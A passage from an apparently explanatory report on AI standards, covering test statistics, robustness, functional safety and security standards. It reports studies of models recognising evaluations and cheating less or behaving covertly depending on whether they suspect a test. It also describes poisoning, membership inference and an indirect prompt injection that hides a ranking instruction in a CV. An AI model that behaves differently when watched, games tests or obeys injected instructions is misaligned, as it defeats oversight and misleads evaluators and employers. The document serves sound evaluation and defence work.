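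The benefits office's fraud software shows why the choice of metric matters. It classified 94,850 of 100,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of about 95 per cent. Software that flagged nobody would reach 99 per cent, because 99,000 of the claims were honest. Recall, the share of fraudulent claims caught, is 80 per cent for the real software and would be zero for software that flagged nobody. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is only 14 per cent, so about six of every seven families whose payments stop have done nothing wrong.

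Two laboratories that share a definition of precision will calculate it in the same way, but they still need someone to tell them whether a precision of 14 per cent is good enough.

SC 42 has a draft International Standard, ISO/IEC 23282, on how to measure the quality of a language system's results, including requirements for implementing the metrics. The draft was open for comments in Finland until 4 November (ISO/IEC, 2026). JTC 21 is handling the same text as a draft European standard (DIN, *Evaluation methods for accurate natural language processing systems*, 2026). If the Commission cites that standard, following its method could bring a presumption of conformity on accuracy. The method would help our insurer measure whether the chatbot understands and answers questions correctly, but it does not test whether a model deceives its users.

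SC 42 has also published a general guide to judging the quality of AI systems. According to AI Standards Hub's *Quality evaluation guidelines for AI systems* (2026), the guide does not state exact metrics or thresholds.

### Documents from ITU and IEEE

ITU's 2025 Recommendation F.748.44 concerns benchmarks for foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. IEEE has authorised P3419, a project on evaluating large language models, and also has a draft on benchmarks for agents, P3777. Benchmarks are useful for ranking models, but the top-ranked model may still be too unreliable for a use such as medical advice, so buyers also need a minimum acceptable score.

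| SC 42 document | Subject | Latest known stage | What it sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing | Published, November 2025 | Method |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Second final draft, February 2026 | Method |
| TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | Registered project, August 2026 | Method |
| TS 42119-8 | Systems that generate text from prompts | Working group draft, June 2026 | Method, without a number of prompts |
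| TS 4213 | Classification | Published, October 2022 | Method and metrics |
| DIS 4213 | Classification and three other tasks | Enquiry, from mid-2026 | Method and metrics |
| DIS 23282 | Language processing | Enquiry, autumn 2026 | Method and metrics |

None of these seven documents mentions a threshold in its scope. This is reasonable for documents that cover every sector, as Bisconti and Galisai argued. Leaving out the number of runs is harder to defend, because the statistics are the same in every sector.

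### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the insurer tests the chatbot in 300 conversations about heart attack symptoms, and it gives the right advice every time. Let p be the true failure rate, the share of such conversations the chatbot would fail in the long run. The chance of success in one conversation is 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.

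With a failure rate of 1 per cent, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. The tester would therefore have seen at least one failure with a probability of about 95 per cent. To find the exact limit, we set the chance of a clean series to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

With 95 per cent confidence, the true failure rate is below 0.99 per cent. When no run fails, statisticians can approximate this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs. The rule works because, for a small failure rate p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

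The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the procedure, not the chance that this particular chatbot is safe. For any system, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that a clean series will lead the tester to set a limit below the true rate.

Even if the limit of 1 per cent is correct, it may not be reassuring. If 20,000 members a year describe such symptoms to the chatbot, nearly 200 of them could still get the wrong advice.

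### The choices left to the tester

The calculation assumes independent runs, but testers often save time by rewording the same cases. Suppose the 300 conversations consist of 30 cases in ten versions each, and the chatbot always treats all ten versions of a case the same way. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 are in Portuguese, the failure rate for Portuguese speakers could be as high as 9.5 per cent, even though the overall result looks excellent.

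Testers also have to grade the answers, and they increasingly use another AI model to do it. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to about 2 per cent. Testers can estimate how often the grader misses failures by having doctors check a sample of the answers, but only if the sample contains enough failures.

A team can also repeat the test until it gets the result it wants. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the team has an even chance of getting a clean series within 14 attempts. If it reports only that series, readers will draw the wrong conclusion even though the arithmetic is correct. This needn't be dishonest, since a team that fixes a minor bug after each failure and starts again may sincerely believe that the earlier series no longer count.

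Whether a system passes can depend more on the pass mark than on the system's quality. A chatbot that fails in 0.5 per cent of conversations has a 61 per cent chance of passing at a laboratory that runs 100 conversations and allows no failures. At a laboratory that runs 1,000 conversations under the same rule, its chance is below 1 per cent.

The right unit for measuring red-teaming results is debatable. If an attack on the chatbot works 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Reporting the failure rate per attempt therefore makes the system look much safer than reporting the rate per determined attacker.

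Part 8 is planned to cover the analysis and interpretation of results and good documentation practice. These clauses could require testers to disclose the choices above, even without prescribing a number of prompts. An insurer comparing two products could then at least see that one had passed a much easier test.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour

Laboratories, government institutes and independent evaluators have developed most of the tests for the most capable models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

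Standards committees know about the AI safety institutes' work. The proposal for Part 8 mentions joint tests that the institutes' international network ran in November 2024 and February 2025, as well as two open-source testing tools, Inspect and Moonshot. But it covers the quality of systems that answer in text, which leaves out much of what the institutes examine.

A test for a dangerous capability differs from the chatbot test because it tries to find the most a model can do. If an evaluator is testing whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, one success in 300 attempts may be alarming. Even 300 failures may only reflect poor prompts, too little time or the lack of a tool that a real attacker would have. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of the method the evaluator tried, but not of methods that nobody tried.

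Tests for misaligned behaviour check whether a model acts against its developer's intentions when given the opportunity. An evaluator might set a programming task with an easy way to cheat and count how often the model cheats. The insurer's test assumes that the chatbot doesn't assess whether the patient is real, but evaluators of the newest models can't assume this.

### When the model suspects a test

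AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

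Suppose an evaluator runs such a model 300 times, sees no misbehaviour and finds the same share of suspicious runs. The model considered that it might be in a test in 288 runs and did not in the other 12. If suspicion makes the model behave better, only these 12 runs show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The same formula with 12 in place of 300 gives a limit of 22 per cent. The evaluator would need about 7,500 runs to get 300 in which the model expressed no suspicion, and even in those it might have suspected a test without writing it down.

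This is a worst case, because considering a possibility is different from believing it, and a model may behave the same either way. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, the share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shapes one of the model's choices. That share was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changes, or in which direction.

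It is hard to predict whether a model will behave better or worse in a test than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. The results moved substantially in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false.

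A smaller experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), points the other way. It added one line to a task with an opportunity to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. The result may also conflict with OpenAI's finding less than it seems to, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured as well as revealing that the task was a test.

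In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported from his work at the independent evaluator Apollo Research that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour. Tests make some models look better than they are and others worse, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction to the score.

Repeating a fixed test reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the model recognises the test. OpenAI has tried to make tests look more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), its researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and let the new model continue them. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a version for agents that use tools. The approach is promising for companies with many users, but outside evaluators and new companies don't have such conversations,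 and old conversations may give the model no opportunity for the rare misbehaviour that most worries evaluators.

A standard could deal with part of the problem by requiring paired tests, in which the evaluator runs the same tasks with and without a stated purpose and reports both failure rates. If the rates differed widely, readers would have reason not to rely on either, while a small difference would be mildly reassuring, though the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

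### Would a standard freeze poor methods?

People who want to wait can point to the speed of these changes. In Hobbhahn's summary, awareness of tests rose from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental model. SC 42 registered its red teaming project in April 2025. If it had fixed a detailed method that spring, the drafters could reasonably have assumed that models seldom notice a test. AISI's 96 per cent would have made that assumption untenable within 20 months. A committee that needs at least 38 weeks for its votes and comments would struggle to keep up, and companies could keep passing the old test and advertising the result while it revised the standard.

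A published test also stops being useful quickly. Its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. For biological weapons, good test material may itself be dangerous to publish.

The case for standardising now starts from the same figures. Hobbhahn's 20.6 per cent, Anthropic's 43 per cent and AISI's 96 per cent come from different tests, and at least the last two count different things, so nobody can use them to calculate how fast suspicion of tests is growing. A government that wanted to restrict models above a certain level of risk would also struggle to compare them, because each developer could choose the method that made its own model look best. Waiting for a mature method leaves that choice with the companies, which have an interest in the result.

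Both sides are partly right, but they are mostly discussing different parts of an evaluation. The calculation for 300 runs will still be correct when today's models are obsolete. Standards bodies could therefore require testers now to report the number of independent cases, the source of the material, the grader's error rate, any discarded series and the results of paired tests. They should leave the choice of test tasks to organisations that can replace the tasks within weeks.

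Full reporting would not make results fully comparable, because two evaluators could still use tasks of different difficulty. Examination boards handle a similar problem by keeping the syllabus, writing new questions each year and adjusting the marks if an exam turns out harder than the last. A government institute could do the same with a secret stock of tasks, though it would have to remeasure their difficulty for each new generation of models.

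### Where testing standards fall short

SC 42 has a clear mandate for ordinary testing. It has registered projects, and the Commission has made a request on accuracy to SC 42's European counterpart. None of SC 42's testing projects is specifically assigned to cover dangerous capabilities or misaligned behaviour. Part 7 applies to all types of AI system and could cover some of this work, but its scope mentions neither subject. People also disagree about who should write such a standard.

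The overview of testing and the 2022 specification on classification are finished, but the parts our insurer needs most, on red teaming and generated text, are not. The insurer can use the published overview to plan its tests but will have to work out the details itself.

Metrics are the strongest part of the existing work. Two assessors who apply the same definition of recall to the same results should get the same figure. They could still disagree on whether a medical chatbot passes, because they may choose different test material and pass marks. SC 42's documents do more to make safety measurable than to define the levels of safety that UNESCO's Recommendation calls for. Medical regulators or health standards committees would be better placed to decide how many missed heart attacks are tolerable.

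The documents overlap most in red teaming and language models. Parts 7 and 8 both cover red teaming, and Part 8 and ISO/IEC 23282 both apply to systems like our chatbot. SC 42 plans for Part 8 to refer to the other two documents where it can, and the working groups are coordinating their drafts. ITU and IEEE are not part of this arrangement. Different benchmarks do no harm while testers are still learning which ones work, as long as nobody treats passing one as equivalent to passing another.

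## Robustness and functional safety

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built for. A system that passes its tests can still fail when the light changes or a user makes a typing error. SC 42 has covered robustness mainly for neural networks, models that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights. It also works with an older IEC committee on functional safety, the engineering of systems so that failures do not injure people.

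Suppose a driverless forklift has a camera, and a neural network labels each image "person" or "clear". The network labels 920 of 1,000 test images correctly.

### What local robustness means

Let f(x) be the network's answer for an image x. We can define the distance d between two images as the largest change in the brightness of any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and choose a maximum distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if:

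f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

If ε is 2, making any of the pixels up to two levels lighter or darker must not change the answer. The same applies to other disturbances, such as rotation. In an example from ISO/IEC (2022), a draft of the standard on formal methods, a picture of a car should still be classified as a "car" when rotated by up to 5 degrees.

A locally robust answer can still be wrong. If a network always answered "clear", it would be locally robust at every image, but the forklift would drive into people. Testers therefore count the images that the network gets right both in their original form and under every allowed disturbance. Our forklift's network meets this test for 610 of the 1,000 images.

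No useful classifier is locally robust everywhere. If an image changes gradually from an empty aisle to an aisle with a person in it, the classifier's answer must change at some point, and near that point a tiny disturbance is enough to change it. The same ISO/IEC draft also describes global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. These suit systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input, unlike a single pixel, has a meaning and engineers can specify its valid range.

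### Three ways to assess it

ISO/IEC (2021), the Technical Report that opens the ISO/IEC 24029 series, covers statistical, formal and empirical methods. Engineers need these methods because they cannot test every possible disturbance to an input. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, if each pixel can change by up to 2 grey levels (ε = 2), it can take five values. The image then has 5^10,000 possible versions, a number with 6,990 digits.

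Part 2 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, published in August 2023, covers formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023). Instead of relying on trials, engineers describe the network mathematically, state the property it should have, and run a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

A simple classifier shows how this can work. It multiplies the brightness of three pixels by 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and labels the image "person" if the total is above zero. If each pixel can change by at most two levels, the total can change by at most 2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 7. An image with a total of 10 therefore keeps the label "person" under every allowed disturbance.

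A real neural network has many layers of units that switch on and off. A verification tool can examine every combination of on and off units, but the number of combinations may double with each added unit. Calculating a range of possible values for each layer is faster, but the ranges tend to be too wide, so the tool may fail to prove something that is true.

Statistical methods apply disturbances to a sample of images and measure the results. They work on larger networks and cover a wider range of conditions, but they cannot rule out failures outside the sample. Empirical methods include field trials, benchmarks and a posteriori testing, in which people judge the outputs afterwards. For example, the maker could drive the forklift around a working warehouse for a month and review every stop.

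The methods work best together. Suppose engineers searched for harmful disturbances and found one for 310 of the 920 images the system got right. They found none for the other 610, but a better search might. If a formal tool then proves that 520 of the 610 are robust and reaches no conclusion on the other 90, the true number of robust images lies between 520 and 610. The 61 per cent is then an upper limit for these images. For new images from the same warehouse, a random sample of 1,000 adds a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

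### Reporting 92 and 61 per cent

ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the enquiry draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, in December 2025. One of its methods measures the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions. The forklift's maker would have to measure performance in both, and would find a drop of 31 percentage points, from 92 to 61 per cent. The draft requires the maker to document its test data and limits, but does not require it to give customers the two figures.

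The draft also allows other measures, which give different results for the same test:

- The drop in performance is 31 percentage points.
- The share of initially correct images that become wrong is 310 out of 920, or 34 per cent.
- The share of all images that the network gets wrong under the disturbance is 390 out of 1,000, or 39 per cent.

With a limit of 35, the forklift would pass on two of these measures and fail on one.

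The draft does not specify an acceptable drop in performance, so the maker has to set its own limit before the assessment and justify it from the task, the context and good practice. The system counts as robust if the drop is below that limit. A maker that has not set a limit at the outset can do so during development, after measuring baseline performance, when it may have a fair idea of what its network can achieve.

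The maker also chooses the size of the disturbance, ε. At an ε of 1, the same network might still classify 800 images correctly. The maker could then truthfully advertise "80 per cent robustness", but a buyer who did not know ε could not compare that figure with a rival's 61 per cent.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the "robustness of what" from the "robustness to what". For the forklift, the first "what" should be its ability to notice people. The 61 per cent figure is the same whether nearly all the 310 new errors are false alarms, which would make the forklift stop annoyingly often, or many are missed people, which would make it dangerous.

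Some of the draft's requirements are easier to check. The maker must test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as dim light with dust on the lens. Once the forklift is in use, the maker must regularly collect representative data and apply the same limits again. An assessor could reject a company that skipped either step.

### Which models the series reaches

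The series covers only neural networks. If the benefits office's fraud software used decision trees, its supplier would have to find guidance elsewhere, even though a small change in a claimant's reported income could also change that software's result.

Language models are neural networks, so they fall within the scope, but the formal methods don't work well on them. Distance between texts is hard to define. Inserting "not" into a medical question is a tiny change to the text but should change the answer completely. The number of variants also grows quickly. A 20-word message with ten acceptable substitutes for each word has about 1.55 billion variants in which exactly five words are replaced.

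An unchanged output is also the wrong test for a chatbot that phrases every answer differently. The health insurer in the previous section would have to test a property of the answer instead, such as whether it tells the user to call an ambulance. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, formal verification methods often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. The report also criticises image research for using mathematically convenient disturbances when the practical ones are rain, fog and changes that people make to a scene.

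The statistical methods carry over better. The Part 3 draft suggests swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding random web addresses to social media posts, then checking whether the output changes. It also distinguishes unusual inputs within a system's intended domain from inputs outside it. For speech recognition built for Germany, background noise is within the domain and Austrian German is outside it. An Austrian buyer can learn what to expect from tests on Austrian speakers, although testing does not make the product suitable for them.

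For now, the insurer can borrow these ideas but has no dedicated robustness standard for language systems. In its 2025 plan, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 mentioned one only as a possible amendment or new project within 36 months.

### The European robustness standard

The Commission's request lists accuracy and robustness separately, but JTC 21 first combined them in one draft, prEN 18229-2. By February 2026, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the working group had dealt with the last objections and was about to send the text to the Commission, before the public enquiry.

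By July, prEN 18229-2 had become a standard on transparency. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official overview from Luxembourg, listed no part on accuracy or robustness. Both subjects returned on 4 August as new projects, prEN 18229-4 on accuracy and prEN 18229-5 on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's entry for the robustness part, shows no draft and gives no reason for the split. The Commission may have found problems in the combined text, or JTC 21 may have wanted to keep one subject from delaying the other.

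The renumbering can mislead companies. A guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for accuracy and robustness. DIN still lists that draft under its old title, but the summary below the title describes transparency.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) expires on 28 February 2027. JTC 21 can presumably reuse much of the combined draft, but a robustness standard with no public draft in August 2026 is very unlikely to be ready before the request expires. The Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025.

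Besides disturbed images, the standard has to cover errors, faults and inconsistencies, because Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient to them as possible. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Systems that continue to learn must also avoid feedback loops, in which a system's own biased outputs become its training data.

The Commission wants the accuracy standard to require providers to choose, measure and declare accuracy levels. Its instructions on robustness include no equivalent requirement. However, Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness that the provider has tested. If the forklift's network counts as high-risk, its buyer should therefore be told the 61 per cent figure as well as the 92 per cent figure.

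Under the division of labour that Bisconti and Galisai recommend, a sectoral standard would have to settle whether 61 per cent is enough. Tamponi and colleagues want a similar division, plus a public repository of tests that providers can extend. The repository is a good idea because tests become outdated faster than standards. But an independent body would have to vet the entries, since a provider has an incentive to propose tests that its own product passes.

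### Resilience and fail-safe design

SC 42's 2025 plan also lists resilience assessment as a new subject, without a project number or stage. Resilience usually means how well a system recovers after something goes wrong, such as how soon the forklift works normally again after sunlight blinds its camera. Luxembourg's list of SC 42's major work in July 2026 does not include the project, though that list is selective.

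IEEE is further along. In 2024 it published IEEE 7009, a standard on fail-safe design for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. IEEE's stated aim was to provide procedures for measuring and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. A buyer could then require a particular level, as with the transparency levels in IEEE 7001.

### Why older safety methods fit learned systems badly

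Functional safety engineers have dealt with machine failures for decades. Their basic standard, IEC 61508, comes from the IEC subcommittee SC 65A and defines four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, level 3 means an average of one dangerous failure every 10 million to 100 million hours.

Testing alone can hardly show that a forklift has fewer than one braking failure per 10 million hours. By the rule of three, that would take 30 million hours without a failure, or almost three and a half years with a thousand forklifts running day and night. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies heavily on careful development. Engineers specify what each part should do, write code to match, and trace every requirement to a test.

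The final draft of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2023) identifies several problems with applying this approach to AI. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like in pixels, so the training images have to take its place. Engineers cannot isolate the part of the network that recognises crouching people and repair it without affecting the rest. Test coverage is of little help, because a test can run every line of code and still miss the one posture that the network fails to recognise. The network's behaviour is hard to predict and can get worse over time, for instance when the warehouse introduces dark uniforms.

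### What TR 5469 and TS 22440 propose

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, distinguishes three uses of AI. For example, a neural network could decide when a forklift brakes, a conventional safety device could guard a forklift that AI steers, or engineers could use AI to help design the forklift's braking system.

The conventional safety device is the easiest to justify. A laser scanner with a simple circuit could stop the forklift whenever anything came within two metres, regardless of the network's output. Engineers could then assess the scanner by the old methods, and the 61 per cent would matter much less for safety. But the forklift would also stop for harmless objects, such as a drifting plastic bag.

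This solution only works if the device can always reach a safe state. Stopping is a safe state for a forklift but not for an aircraft in flight. The insurer's chatbot has no obvious safe state either, because someone having a heart attack could die if it stopped responding.

Where the network has to be part of the safety function, the report's other measures include redundancy and diversity, which means using several components that work differently. Suppose each of two detectors misses one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million cases. But if both were trained on the same images and a tenth of their failures coincide, this happens about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often. The report also covers monitoring in use and has an annex on which software techniques from IEC 61508 apply to AI.

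TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so it cannot contain requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to supply them. It began as one document, and in May 2024 ISO/IEC registered three parts, on requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, gives details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety. In its 2025 plan, SC 42 planned to publish the series within 36 months and then consider making it a full International Standard. Luxembourg's overview still listed it as under development in July 2026.

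### Why the committees could share this work

SC 42's working group on trustworthiness prepared TR 5469 with SC 65A. In 2023 the two committees set up the joint working group that is writing TS 22440 for the planned joint ballot with JTC 21.

Their different expertise probably helped SC 65A and SC 42 work together. SC 42 understood neural networks but lacked a safety tradition comparable to SC 65A's, and SC 65A's standard fitted neural networks badly. Their readers also overlap, since a forklift maker, for example, needs only one safety case. The two committees could also build on existing terms and methods, whereas SC 42 and UNESCO had no common starting point for impact assessment.

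Legal requirements were also less of an obstacle to sharing a text. Functional safety is not one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request, so JTC 21 did not have to match TS 22440 to the AI Act article by article. However, following TS 22440 will not by itself bring a presumption of conformity with the Act.

The series was still unfinished more than two years after its registration, so sharing the work has not made it quick. But it has spared manufacturers two competing sets of requirements.

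### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The committees also avoided the hardest ethical question, which is how much risk people should have to bear. The scope of TS 22440 covers risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, but not the acceptable level of risk, which an engineer needs to know before choosing a safety level.

Suppose a regulator decides that forklifts may expose a warehouse worker to a risk of death of at most 1 in 100,000 per year. The worker spends 1,500 hours a year near a forklift, and one braking failure in ten is fatal. The highest acceptable failure rate is then:

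0.00001 / (1,500 × 0.1) ≈ 0.000000067 per hour

This is one failure in about 15 million hours, which falls within level 3. If the regulator accepted a risk of 1 in 10,000, the limit would be one failure in 1.5 million hours, which falls within level 2. Choosing which risk to accept is an ethical decision, and engineers then calculate the required level from that risk.

Some regulators make this choice openly. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the limit of tolerable risk at about 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. Because these limits are published, people can dispute whether workers should bear ten times as much risk as the public.

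Leaving the decision to sectors makes sense where a sector has a capable regulator and its own standards. For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) applies the car industry's functional safety standards to AI. This approach works less well for new products that no regulator clearly covers, because the maker then sets its own limit. It also doesn't help with the benefits office, because functional safety covers injury, not lost rent money.

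An hourly failure rate can also hide failures that happen together. If one software update stops a thousand forklifts from detecting people in dark uniforms, they all become dangerous at once. *Science of Safe AI* gives a similar example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe decision. Regulators should therefore ask how many copies of a network are in use as well as how often each one fails.

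### Finished methods and missing limits

Both subjects have a clear mandate. The Commission has asked for a robustness standard, and SC 42 and SC 65A have agreed to work together on functional safety. The documents differ more in how far they have progressed:

| Document | Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 | Overview of robustness methods | Published, 2021 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods | Published, August 2023 |
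| DIS 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Enquiry vote closed, spring 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness under the AI Act | Project begun August 2026, no draft listed |
| SC 42 project on resilience | Resilience assessment | Named in 2025, no stage given |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | Published, 2024 |
| TR 5469 | Functional safety and AI, overview | Published, January 2024 |
| TS 22440, three parts | Functional safety and AI, requirements and guidance | Under development, July 2026 |

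The Part 3 draft comes close to a measurable requirement, because two assessors should reach the same verdict on the forklift once the maker has specified the disturbance, the measure and the limit. SC 42 could make results easier to compare, without choosing a limit for every sector, by requiring makers to publish the size of the disturbance and the performance before and after it. Functional safety already has a numerical scale, but engineers have no agreed way to show that a neural network meets the scale's stricter levels.

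The documents overlap but do not obviously conflict. Part 3 treats deliberately manipulated inputs as a robustness problem, so it is close in scope to the security standards. A conflict is most likely between the ISO/IEC 24029 series and prEN 18229-5. If JTC 21 defines disturbances or measures differently, companies will have to repeat their tests for Europe.

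## Security: three documents on one subject

Security deals with people who deliberately search for the change that does the most damage, rather than with accidents such as a typing error or a change in the light. Three documents now cover the security of AI systems: the international standard ISO/IEC 27090, the European standard EN 304 223, and prEN 18282, a draft that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act. Each comes from a different committee with its own timetable, but they describe largely the same attacks.

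Suppose the recruitment company from the section on quality management sells its ranking software to employers in the EU and Canada.

### The attacks

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from. If the company retrains its software on past applications, someone could submit hundreds of invented CVs to teach the model to favour graduates of one college. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component, such as a language model that the company downloads and adapts.

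In evasion, the attacker crafts an input that the model will misjudge, without changing the model itself. Prompt injection is a related attack on systems that take instructions in ordinary language. For example, a job applicant could add a line of white text to the white page of a CV, instructing the recruiter's software to rank it first. This is an indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives inside a document rather than being typed by the recruiter.

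Confidentiality attacks extract information. A rival could send the software thousands of CVs and use the rankings to train a copy. An attacker could use a technique called membership inference to find out whether a particular person's file was in the training data, and so whether she had once applied for a job elsewhere.

### ETSI and its baseline standard

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), best known for mobile phone standards, is one of three standards bodies that EU law recognises, with CEN and CENELEC. Companies, universities and public agencies join ETSI directly, but take part in CEN and CENELEC through a national body. ETSI still needs the votes of the national standards organisations to adopt a formal European standard. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* presents those votes as a source of the AI security standard's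 authority.

EN 304 223 grew out of a UK public consultation on a code of practice, according to Cadzow's slides on ETSI's work for a workshop of the Polish EU presidency. The British trade association techUK adds, in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, that the standard builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. ETSI first published the text as a Technical Specification in April 2025, with 13 principles and 72 items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The national vote ended on 8 December, and ETSI adopted the European standard the same day.

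ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the final text, still has 72 provisions, which run from design to disposal. At least one "shall" appears in 49 of them, and the other 23 contain only recommendations. Whoever operates a system must log what it and its users do, but ETSI only recommends analysing the logs for signs of an attack, so an employer could record an attack, never read the logs and still conform. Developers must test a system before releasing it, but using independent testers is only a recommendation.

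The Commission did not ask for this standard, and Estonia's standards catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for it.

### The standard for the AI Act and the international guide

JTC 21's working group on cybersecurity wrote prEN 18282 to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. CEN's enquiry draft, from May 2026, follows the article closely. It covers the attacks the Act names (data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws") and sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each.

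The draft leaves out conventional cybersecurity. If a thief uses a stolen password to log in to the company's server and copy the model, other standards cover the defences against password theft. EN 304 223 is broader here, since it also covers access control, cloud contracts and staff training.

ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), comes from the information security committee, SC 27, rather than SC 42. It came out on 14 October, four years after the work began. According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a review on the specialist site ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page on each explaining what the attack is, what it can lead to, and how to detect and mitigate it. The document is an International Standard, but ISO's summary describes it as guidance.

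| | ISO/IEC 27090 | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | SC 27, working group 4 | ETSI's committee on securing AI | JTC 21, working group 5 |
| Legal basis | None | None | Commission's request, for Article 15(5) of the AI Act |
| Content | Guidance | Requirements and recommendations | Requirements, with guidance in annexes |
| Presumption of conformity | No | No | Yes, if the Commission cites it |
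| Latest known stage | Published, October 2026 | Published, December 2025 | Enquiry from May 2026 |

In June 2026, the iTeh standards catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date for prEN 18282. That is less than seven weeks before the Commission's request expires, so even a short delay could push publication past the expiry date.

DIN took comments from the German public until 15 July. If JTC 21 uses CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 shortcut, it can leave those comments for the next edition. Waiting is riskier for security than for most subjects, because attackers can exploit a weakness while the committee works on the revision.

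### What the recruitment company has to read

None of the three documents is compulsory. The company has the strongest reason to follow prEN 18282, because the Act's requirements for hiring software apply from December 2027 and the standard, if cited, would give the company a presumption of conformity with Article 15(5). A Canadian customer has no use for that presumption, but might write EN 304 223 into a contract because an assessor can check its provisions one by one. The company's engineers would probably learn most about the attacks from ISO/IEC 27090.

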